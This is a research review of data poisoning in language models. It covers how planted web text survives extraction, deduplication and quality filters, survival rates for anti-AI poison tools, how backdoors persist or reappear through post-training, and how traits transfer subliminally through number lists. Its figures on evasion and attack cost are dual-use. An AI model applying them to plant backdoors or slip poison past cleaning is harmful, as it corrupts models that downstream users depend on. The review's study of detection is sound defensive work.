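# Do poisoned tokens survive data cleaning and change a language model's embeddings, and how can the change be detected?

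## How text becomes tokens and vectors, and what it means for poison to persist

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack on a machine-learning model in which the attacker controls part of the training data, by inserting samples or modifying existing ones. Large language models are an obvious target because they learn to predict text from enormous collections, mostly taken from the public web, where anyone can write. Before training, developers clean this text by extracting it from web pages, removing duplicates and filtering out what looks like junk. Poison is text that an attacker has placed or altered to change what the model learns, and some of it can get through the cleaning.

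Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a style or a topic, and NIST calls it a "backdoor pattern". Poisoning can also work without a trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained some of their models on planted conversations that always favoured one product over its rival, and the resulting bias could affect any user who asked the model to compare the two.

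Whether poisoned tokens "survive" and "change the embeddings" involves several questions, though people often ask them as one. Following some text into a model helps show why they are separate.

### One sentence, from letters to hidden states

BERT, a small Google model from 2018, handles its input in much the same way as newer models do. In *BERT Word Embeddings Tutorial*, McCormick and Ryan (2019) gave it the sentence "After stealing money from the bank vault, the bank robber was seen fishing ...", which uses the word "bank" three times.

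The tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each piece with its number. Every word in the example sentence is in BERT's vocabulary, so each becomes one token. "Robber" is 27,307, "river" is 2,314, and "bank" is 2,924 all three times. With punctuation and two markers for the start and the end, the sentence comes to 22 tokens. The tokeniser splits rarer words. "Embeddings" becomes four pieces, "em", "bed", "ding" and "s", with the last three marked as continuing a word. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the general rule that frequent words stay whole and infrequent ones split into smaller meaningful parts. An unusual string that an adversary plants may therefore have no token of its own, and may reach the model as a run of ordinary pieces that also appear in innocent words.

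The model then looks up each token in the embedding table, a matrix with one row of learned numbers for each item in the vocabulary. Token 2,924, for example, retrieves row 2,924. The *Embedding* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library for training models, calls this component "a simple lookup table". It does not check or filter tokens. In the standard version of BERT, the table has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers, according to *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). That makes about 23.4 million numbers, roughly a fifth of the 110 million parameters that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports for the whole model.

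If *E* is the table and *t* the number of the token at some position, the vector that enters BERT's first layer is

*E*[*t*] + a vector for the position + a vector for the segment,

where the segment vector marks which of two possible input sentences the token belongs to. Up to this point the neighbouring words have played no part. They come in with the layers, of which this BERT has twelve. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, describes the usual two steps inside a layer: an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small network then processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state there.

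McCormick and Ryan summed the last four layers of hidden states for each of the three "banks" and compared the sums by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The "bank" in "bank robber" scored 0.94 against the one in "bank vault" and 0.69 against the river "bank", although all three started from the same row of the table. These scores come from one sentence in one model, so they are weak evidence on their own, but in general a token has one row in the table and a separate hidden state for each context and layer.

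A changed row feeds into the hidden states of its token wherever that token occurs. But a change in the layers can alter what the model does with "bank" next to "river" and leave row 2,924 exactly as it was, so a defender who inspects only the table would miss it.

Newer models are larger and use context differently. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to Trodet. BERT's layers draw on the words on both sides of a token, whereas in GPT-style models, as Devlin and colleagues note, a token can draw only on the words to its left. A trigger in a GPT-style model can therefore affect its own hidden states and those of later tokens, but not those of earlier tokens.

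"Embedding" also refers to the vectors that search systems compute for whole documents. That is a separate subject, and *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a page from the software-security non-profit OWASP, gives it a separate entry.

### Cleaning is over before the table exists

Before training, an embedding table holds random numbers. Training adjusts its rows, along with the model's other weights, using the text the developer kept after cleaning. The cleaning filters operate on text. Some are small trained models, but they have their own weights and finish running before the language model's training begins.

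The embedding table inside a language model is usually trained along with the rest of the model, not in a separate stage, so a poisoned token does not travel through the embedding layer and get caught there. OWASP's page may give the impression that it does, since it lists "embedding (converting text into numerical vectors)" beside pre-training and fine-tuning as a stage that poisoning can target.

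The term "poisoned token" is imprecise, because a token's number doesn't record which document it came from. The word "bank" has the number 2,924 in both planted and ordinary documents. Training on a planted document makes small adjustments to the model's weights, which are mixed with the adjustments from all the other text. Examining the finished model for these effects and searching the dataset for the planted text are separate tasks, and neither can replace the other. NIST warns that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

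### Survival, change and persistence

The original question divides into parts that need different experiments.

- **Does the poisoned text survive cleaning?** This is a question about a dataset. A tester can plant known text, run the cleaning and count what is left, without training a language model at all.
- **Does the surviving text change embedding rows or hidden states?** Such a change is a representation shift, and it has meaning only relative to a matched clean control, a model trained in the same way on the same data minus the poison. Two training runs differ somewhat even with no adversary involved, so a difference between models is not yet evidence of poison.
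- **Does the change outlast later training?** This is persistence. Developers normally follow pretraining, the long first phase on web text, with post-training on curated examples, and the tester has to measure again after each stage.

Poison can survive in the training data without changing the model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers inserted them directly, so they knew the poison was in the data. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but they saw no successful attacks with 100. Because the test looked only at what the models wrote, 100 documents could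 still have changed the models' hidden states too weakly to affect their output.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They first estimate how often planted web comments would reach a training set. They then train separate models to test whether such comments have any effect, since being included in the data does not show that they do.

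A model can also change and then change back, at least in its behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers planted a backdoor in models of three sizes during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, using only clean pairs. Afterwards, a reward model's scores for the answers had similar distributions with and without the trigger. Clean training had deactivated the backdoor, though matching scores do not prove that the weights returned to their earlier values.

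Whether poison persists also depends on which effect one expects to last. One of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried was a jailbreak, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After clean post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones, so the attack had failed by the attacker's measure. But the poisoning had still changed the models, which often produced incoherent text when the prompt contained the trigger.

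A backdoor can also be barely detectable after pretraining and appear only after fine-tuning, which is the most awkward case for a defender. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on poisoned text and then post-trained them on clean data only. The backdoor hardly showed right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests, but it appeared once fine-tuning had taught them that format. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the best-performing version succeeded on 92.0% of triggered prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after a last stage of reinforcement learning. Clean controls never showed the behaviour. Since every later stage used clean data, the decisive change must already have been in the weights at the end of pretraining, when a behavioural test would have found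 almost nothing. A negative result therefore applies only to the test used and the stage at which it was run.

### How much poison, and how much success

The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poison. It can be measured in tokens or in documents, and the two rates can differ widely. Zhang and colleagues count tokens, so their usual rate of 0.1% would mean a billion poisoned tokens in every trillion. Graf and colleagues estimate inclusion per document, and they count a whole web page as poisoned even though the planted comment averages only 37.5 words.

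A poisoning rate can mislead if the absolute number is missing, even when the rate's unit is stated. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest. The attack worked on both models with the same number of poisoned documents, although the rate was more than twenty times lower for the largest.

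The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Papers also count successes differently. Hu and colleagues give the model 32 attempts at each prompt and record a success if any attempt shows the behaviour. This suits a deployed system that will receive the trigger many times, but allowing only one attempt per prompt would give an equal or lower rate. Souly and colleagues instead judged their gibberish attack by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a language model predicts a text.

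A success rate also needs a matching measurement on inputs without the trigger, because a model that writes gibberish whatever the prompt doesn't necessarily have a backdoor. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. They recorded how often the model behaved normally with no trigger and with a similar but incorrect one. Ordinary capability tests can't replace these measurements, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model.

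### Writing on the web and editing the weights

All of this assumes an adversary who works through text. The adversary described by Zhang and colleagues can add documents up to a set budget, but cannot choose when they appear in training, does not know the model's architecture or tokeniser, and cannot influence post-training. NIST calls this capability "training data control".

Another adversary has what NIST calls "model control" and can alter the weights directly. Trodet describes someone who downloads a published model, edits it and distributes the result to people who think it is the original, without touching the training pipeline. This attack uses no poisoned text, so the question of whether it survives data cleaning doesn't arise, and a clean dataset is no evidence that the distributed copy is unaltered. The defender's remaining questions are whether the weights have changed and whether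 the change will last through any further training.

An attacker who edits weights directly can confine the change to a few rows of the embedding table or to a single layer, while one who posts poisoned text on the web has to accept whatever changes training makes, spread over whichever weights it affects. Showing that a check finds edited rows therefore doesn't show that it can find poison that came in through a web crawl.

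Fine-tuning experiments fall between these two adversaries. The attacker still works through data, but usually controls a far larger share of it. Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of a sentiment dataset and fine-tuned BERT on it to study how the embedding rows of trigger tokens move. Souly and colleagues needed to poison less than 0.0002% of the training tokens for their largest model. The first figure is a share of examples and the second is a share of tokens, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain. A shift that is obvious in the embedding table at the higher dose may be invisible at the lower one.

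## Measuring how much poison gets through data cleaning

Text that an adversary posts on the web reaches a model's training data only if a crawler stores the page, an extractor keeps the planted part, and the page passes the developer's filters. Many poisoning experiments, including those of Souly and colleagues, skip these steps, so they don't measure how much of the poison would have reached the training data from the web.

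Most open datasets of English web text start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new crawl roughly every month. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies every document in FineWeb and DCLM, and 97% of those available in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train the open Olmo 3 models. Commercial developers reveal far less about how they clean their data, so researchers have made nearly all their measurements on open pipelines.

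### What each cleaning step tests

Cleaning starts with extraction, which turns a page's HTML code into plain text. Extractors are designed to keep the main content and drop menus, advertisements and other boilerplate, but they differ in which text they keep. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three extractors on 2,000 generated pages that held only titles, metadata and links. FineWeb's extractor found no main text in 1,999 of the pages, while the other two kept the text of the links. Extraction doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so a stranger's comment under an article can be extracted as part of the article.

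The next step applies simple rules, many of them taken from the pipeline for DeepMind's Gopher model, to remove error pages, lists and gibberish. The rules discard pages with too few words, odd word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition, and they require a couple of common words such as "the" and "of".

A language filter then estimates how likely the page is to be in English. Both Dolma 3 and FineWeb discard pages that score below 0.65. The filter does not check whether the sentences make sense. For example, FineWeb's filter scored a machine-generated page at 0.985 even though it contained the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas".

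The quality classifier is another small model, trained on examples of text developers want, such as Wikipedia articles or educational pages. It scores each new page by how closely it resembles those examples. Dolma 3 uses a different score cutoff for each topic. A fluent page that looks educational can score well even if it contains false claims, because the classifier cannot check facts.

None of these steps was designed with an adversary in mind, because developers choose them for their effect on general model performance. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) tested each step used to build *FineWeb2*, a dataset covering more than a thousand languages, by training pairs of models with 1.46 billion parameters. The models in each pair differed only in whether their data had gone through the step, and the researchers compared their scores on standard benchmarks. This is a sensible way to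 find filters that improve models in general, but a filter could remove a backdoor without raising these scores, since a backdoor need not lower them.

### What deduplication can match

Deduplication makes training more efficient and usually improves the model. It could also defend against poisoning, because an adversary has to plant something many times for a model to learn it. Whether it does depends on how the deduplication method defines a duplicate.

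The most common method is MinHash. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used it. MinHash treats a document as the set of all the short word sequences in it; FineWeb uses sequences of five words. The similarity of two documents *A* and *B* is then

*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of sequences that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either.

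Computing *s* for every pair among billions of documents is impractical, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every distinct sequence in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents' minimums match if that sequence occurs in both and differ otherwise. The chance of a match is therefore *s*, the fraction of the combined distinct sequences that occur in both documents.

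One hash function gives a very noisy answer. FineWeb uses 112 and, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains, divides the resulting minimums into 14 buckets of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 minimums agree in at least one bucket. All 8 agree in a given bucket with probability *s*⁸, and no bucket agrees with probability (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, so the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

For *s* = 0.75, *s*⁸ is about 0.10 and the chance of a match about 77%. For *s* = 0.5, *s*⁸ is only 0.004 and the chance falls to 5%. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the same scheme, but RefinedWeb uses 450 buckets of 20, which costs much more computation and gives a sharper cutoff:

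| Similarity *s* | Match with 14 buckets of 8 (FineWeb) | Match with 450 buckets of 20 (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | practically 100% |

Suppose two unrelated 500-word pages carry the same 40-word comment. Each page has 496 five-word sequences, and the two share the 36 inside the comment. Their similarity is 36/956, or about 0.04. MinHash is designed to find copied pages, and with FineWeb's settings it would match such a pair less than once in ten billion times. Pages that share only a short phrase are even less similar.

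Even when an adversary plants copies of a whole page, deduplication keeps one page from each group of near-copies. FineWeb2 then records how many near-copies each surviving document had and repeats documents from the group sizes that fared best in its filtering, up to ten times. A count of poison should therefore cover the final training mix, not just the deduplicated dataset.

Some pipelines also look for repeats inside documents. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM, describes a method that uses suffix arrays, a kind of sorted index, to find and remove strings of a set length that occur more than once anywhere in the dataset. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) removes exact copies, then near-copies with MinHash, and then repeated passages with suffix arrays. The first stage left 12.7 billion documents, and the other two reduced that to 9.7 billion. The suffix-array stage could well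 remove a long comment pasted word for word across thousands of sites. It would miss a phrase shorter than its minimum length or a claim worded differently each time.

### From a web page to a training set

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could get content into a large dataset. The first, split-view poisoning, exploits the fact that some image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the content afresh. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what later users receive. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, and $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied. The second, frontrunning, targets sites such as Wikipedia that are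 copied into datasets as snapshots. Wikipedia's volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, but its snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an edit made just before one could stay in the dataset long after the live page was restored.

These attacks mostly bypass data cleaning rather than test it. In a split-view attack, the content changes after the dataset's maintainers check it. The expired-domain figures are for images with captions, so they don't indicate how much planted text a language-model pipeline would keep.

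Graf and colleagues set out to measure that for comments on ordinary websites. Their adversary has no access to the training pipeline and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that one attempt to plant a comment ends with a poisoned page in the training set, as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extractor keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters).

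For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found signs of a comment system on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in the archived pages with poisoned questions and answers and ran the pages through Dolma 3's extractor, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters came last. The rules passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, the English filter 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what was left, which together make 5.5%. The whole chain gives

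0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. The introduction of the paper gives 0.15% instead, but 0.13% is what the stage figures produce.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned pages were enough for the attack to work. Getting that many into the training set would take about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. Most attempts would fail at once because the page has no comments. Only about 6,500 comments would be posted, which is well within the reach of automated posting. However, Souly and colleagues planted much longer texts, so a comment of a few dozen words would add much less poisoned text per page. No one has shown that 250 pages with such comments would be enough for the same attack.

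The poison itself had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their natural comments and 5.5% of the time with poisoned ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had got through, but this did not significantly improve survival. Both results make sense if passing depends mostly on the page around the comment. For example, a page in German fails the English filter regardless of its comments. Adding a deduplication step also made no difference, as the MinHash arithmetic would suggest. That step compared whole documents, so the result doesn't cover Olmo 3's later search for repeated passages.

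The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and the rest were image banners or signals the researchers could not classify. Common Crawl stores pages without running the scripts that fetch advertisements. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared inside separate frames whose text the host page cannot read. A few slots contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. The test left out sponsored articles and other material that a site's owner chooses to publish.

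The 0.13% estimate may be too high. The team tested posting only on its own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. On real sites, moderators or anti-spam software might have blocked the posts. The 3.4% also includes pages that show comments but don't accept them from everyone. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. If that share holds for the original sample, an adversary without accounts would succeed about 0.03% of the time and would need more than 800,000 attempts to succeed on 250 pages.

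The estimate also comes from one English pipeline, and languages with less data may be more exposed to poisoning. Of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, only 474 have more than a thousand documents. In any of the others, 250 poisoned pages would make up at least a fifth of the data.

### Poison that people have already put online

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. By 2026 several groups opposed to AI were openly running tools meant to interfere with training, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the output of some of these tools into Common Crawl. One tool, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to AI crawlers. Others, such as Nepenthes and Iocaine, are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. Their main purpose is to waste the crawler's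 time, but a model might also be trained on the pages.

Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The researchers checked the stored pages because a site can appear in the archive even if the crawler never received its generated text. They then searched the published version of FineWeb for 36 Nepenthes pages captured in two earlier crawls, and found one. This is consistent with their reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, which kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages. At that rate, about one of the 36 would be kept.

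The numbers are tiny next to the hundreds of millions of documents in those crawls, and the tools' own developers ran all three sources. But this is real text that went through real crawling and cleaning, which HALFLIFE's simulated comments did not. To get more precise rates, the team also ran about a thousand Poison Fountain texts and thousands of tarpit pages through reconstructions of three text pipelines, including that of C4, an older web dataset:

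| Text going in | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages (generator trained on web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Survival rates in each row vary too much between pipelines for any single rate to be representative. About half of the Poison Fountain texts survived C4, while almost none survived DCLM. DCLM also removed nearly everything else, including the genuine documentation, so its result isn't evidence of good detection. Most Poison Fountain text reads like technical documentation, and the pipelines removed it for that format. FineWeb removed genuine documentation even more often than it removed the poison.

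The filters used to clean the training data of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, almost the same share as for ordinary GitHub files (95.0%). Three annotators found invented functions, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of a sample of the Poison Fountain code, and in 65.2% of the sampled files that passed the filters. This test assumes that somebody would upload the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's data comes from.

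The researchers also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters alongside clean versions of the same documents. The survival rates for poisoned and clean text never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned text survived at a higher rate. These attacks are known to affect models, but there is no such evidence for Poison Fountain because the researchers trained no models on its output.

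### Poison that filters do catch

Filters can be very effective against poison that looks like gibberish. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to let a dataset's owner prove that someone trained a model on it. The method teaches the model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. It uses optimisation to find other token sequences that push the model's weights in the same direction as training on the secret would. Poisoning fewer than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough. The poison is a jumble of word fragments, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated every piece of it as low quality.

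This is the clearest case of cleaning working as a defence, but the result doesn't extend to poison in general. The researchers didn't try to disguise the text, and they expect that others could make it less conspicuous. They also suggest filtering out text with high perplexity. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison but give no figure for ordinary text, so it's hard to tell how much clean data such a filter would remove. With Poison Fountain, the filter would tend to remove ordinary text before the poison, because the poison is more predictable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, using a smaller model, measured a median perplexity of 31 for Poison Fountain and 42 for FineWeb.

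Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments survive this step, using comments from the four attacks in the earlier pretraining study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. They took pages that had passed every filter and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What the test looked for | Documents in which it survived rewriting |
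|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Question repeated word for word after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company's product beats another's | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all of the strange strings but kept about two-thirds of the claims. This is expected, because a good paraphrase preserves a sentence's meaning even when the sentence is false. Rewriting is therefore useful against backdoors with an odd trigger but of little use against planted opinions. The test used one model and one prompt, and a different prompt might remove more.

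Researchers have not found a dependable filter for fine-tuning data either, even though these datasets are small enough to inspect more closely. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge of quality on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations detected no poison. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean finding every poisoned example with no false alarms. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports slightly better results. Selecting examples by quality removed some of the poison, especially the openly harmful kind, but training on the high-quality examples that remained could still weaken a model's safety.

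### If developers filter less

Developers may filter less in the future, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared models trained on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with models trained on five filtered versions of it. An English filter alone kept 28.2% of the tokens, a reproduction of RefinedWeb's filters kept 13%, and the full DCLM pipeline kept 2.1%. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the filtered versions. Large models also tolerated pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, and eventually improved by training on them.

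The sample had only 670 million tokens. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that unfiltered data would overtake data cleaned with RefinedWeb's filters at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training, about two thousand times the largest training runs they cite. They expect filtering to stay important wherever computing power is scarce.

HALFLIFE's figures give a rough estimate of how dropping the filters would change exposure. Without the last factor of 0.055, about 2.4% of attempts to plant a comment would succeed instead of 0.13%, and 250 poisoned pages would take some 10,000 attempts instead of 190,000. But the clean pages that filters now discard would also get in. Poisoned pages would become 18 times as numerous and pages with ordinary comments 14 times, so the poisoned share of pages with comments would rise by only about a third. Less filtering is therefore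 a serious problem if the effect of poison depends on the number of poisoned documents, as Souly and colleagues' results indicate, but a small one if it depends on their share. Dropping the filters would also let in crude poison like that in *Winter Soldier*, which a quality classifier catches today.

Mohri and colleagues measured how well their models predicted ordinary text and performed on some standard benchmarks, but they did not look for backdoors. They note that false text which looks normal can harm a model, for example if the training data repeats often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen. In a small check, they found that Common Crawl pages supporting the right answer to an exam question outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one. This is reassuring about accidental errors on the web, but an adversary would pick a subject on which there is little other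 text.

### Proposed changes to the pipeline

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to cleaning, none of which they tested. One is for extractors to recognise comments and either drop them or filter them separately from the article. This would address the weakness they found, where a 40-word comment can pass because it is filtered together with the rest of the page. But dropping all comments would also remove a lot of useful discussion, and neither option would stop Poison Fountain, where the site's owner serves the poison as the main text.

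Another proposal is to use provenance by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend a related use of provenance because they could not trace Poison Fountain by its content. The service writes new text for every request, and each error the annotators confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 documents, so a search for known errors would find nothing elsewhere. Reading the forums where people announce such tools and noting the addresses did work, but a list made this way misses anyone who runs a tool without announcing it.

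The most direct defence would be to check whether the content is correct, which the same team recommends for undisclosed sources, but their results show that this is hard to automate. A check for functions that don't exist in Python's standard library flagged 3.4% of the relevant Poison Fountain files and 3.8% of the genuine ones. The team also asked six language models to mark the errors that human annotators had found. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the best model scored 0.57 against the human labels, while the annotators scored 0.92 among themselves.

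Graf and colleagues' last proposal is to compare successive crawls of the same page and treat it as riskier if new comments have appeared. Busy sites gain legitimate comments all the time, so this could only be a reason for a closer look. Carlini and colleagues had earlier suggested two defences that also depend on time. The first is for dataset maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that changes if the content does, so that users can tell when a download no longer matches what the maintainers saw. Six of the ten datasets in their study adopted this, although it also rejects harmless changes such as a resized image. The second is for sites like Wikipedia, where maintainers can take snapshots in random order or hold back new edits until moderators have had time to undo the bad ones. Holding text back helps only on moderated sites, so it would not help with an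 abandoned blog that still accepts comments.

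## Poison that looks harmless document by document

Apart from deduplication, nearly every filter described so far judges one document at a time. Even if such a filter caught every false claim, odd string and harmful instruction, some poison could still get through, because what a model learns from an example may not be visible in the example. It can depend on which model wrote the text, which model learns from it and what else is in the dataset. The evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments, most of them since 2025.

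### A trait carried by lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which has five steps:

1. The researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
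3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second copy of the model, the student, trains on the remaining lists and never sees the instruction about the animal.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that when the animal was an owl, student models in the original study named owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud's team also passed on broadly harmful behaviour from a misaligned teacher to students, even after removing numbers with negative associations.

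An inspector who read these lists one by one would find nothing about owls. Part of the signal may lie in how often each number occurs across the dataset. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only how often each number came first in an answer. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An inspector with clean lists for comparison might notice a shift in frequencies across thousands of lists, but not in a single list.

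The usual explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) begins with the simplest case, in which the teacher takes a single training step. Call the resulting change in its weights Δ_T. If the step is small, the teacher's output for some unrelated prompt changes by *J*Δ_T, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. The student now trains to copy that output. If it reduces the squared error by gradient descent, its first step is

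Δ_S = η *J*ᵀ*J* Δ_T,

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two steps is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖*J*Δ_T‖².

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is a squared length, which can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the prompt was about. If the teacher's output changed at all, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction and so picks up a little of the trait. A student with different starting weights would have a different matrix *J*, so the overlap would no longer be a square and could have either sign.

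The argument doesn't guarantee that the overlap stays positive over the many steps of real training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%. Its training updates were barely aligned with the direction that would have improved its digit classification, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But when the researchers removed the small aligned part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, which indicates that most of the student's ability came from that part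 adding up over many steps.

### Whether the models must share a starting point

In the original study, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must have the same starting weights. On this view, the teacher's instruction affects its numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, and only a model with the same internal structure can pick up the same trait from those numbers. An attacker could then poison only models whose starting weights were available, which would include every open model that somebody else fine-tunes.

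As a strict rule, the condition no longer holds. Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and the student had in common and compared each student with control students trained on lists from an unbiased model:

| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
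| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

So number lists can affect an unrelated model, but usually very little. The strongest effects between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its written output, those that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. Developers use these probabilities when they train one model to imitate another, but an outsider who plants text doesn't control them.

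Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to be a reliable channel. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The preference transferred only when the set of added weights was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not essential. The sensitivity to context is a problem for defenders as well as attackers, since a test with the wrong system prompt could miss a trait that the model has.

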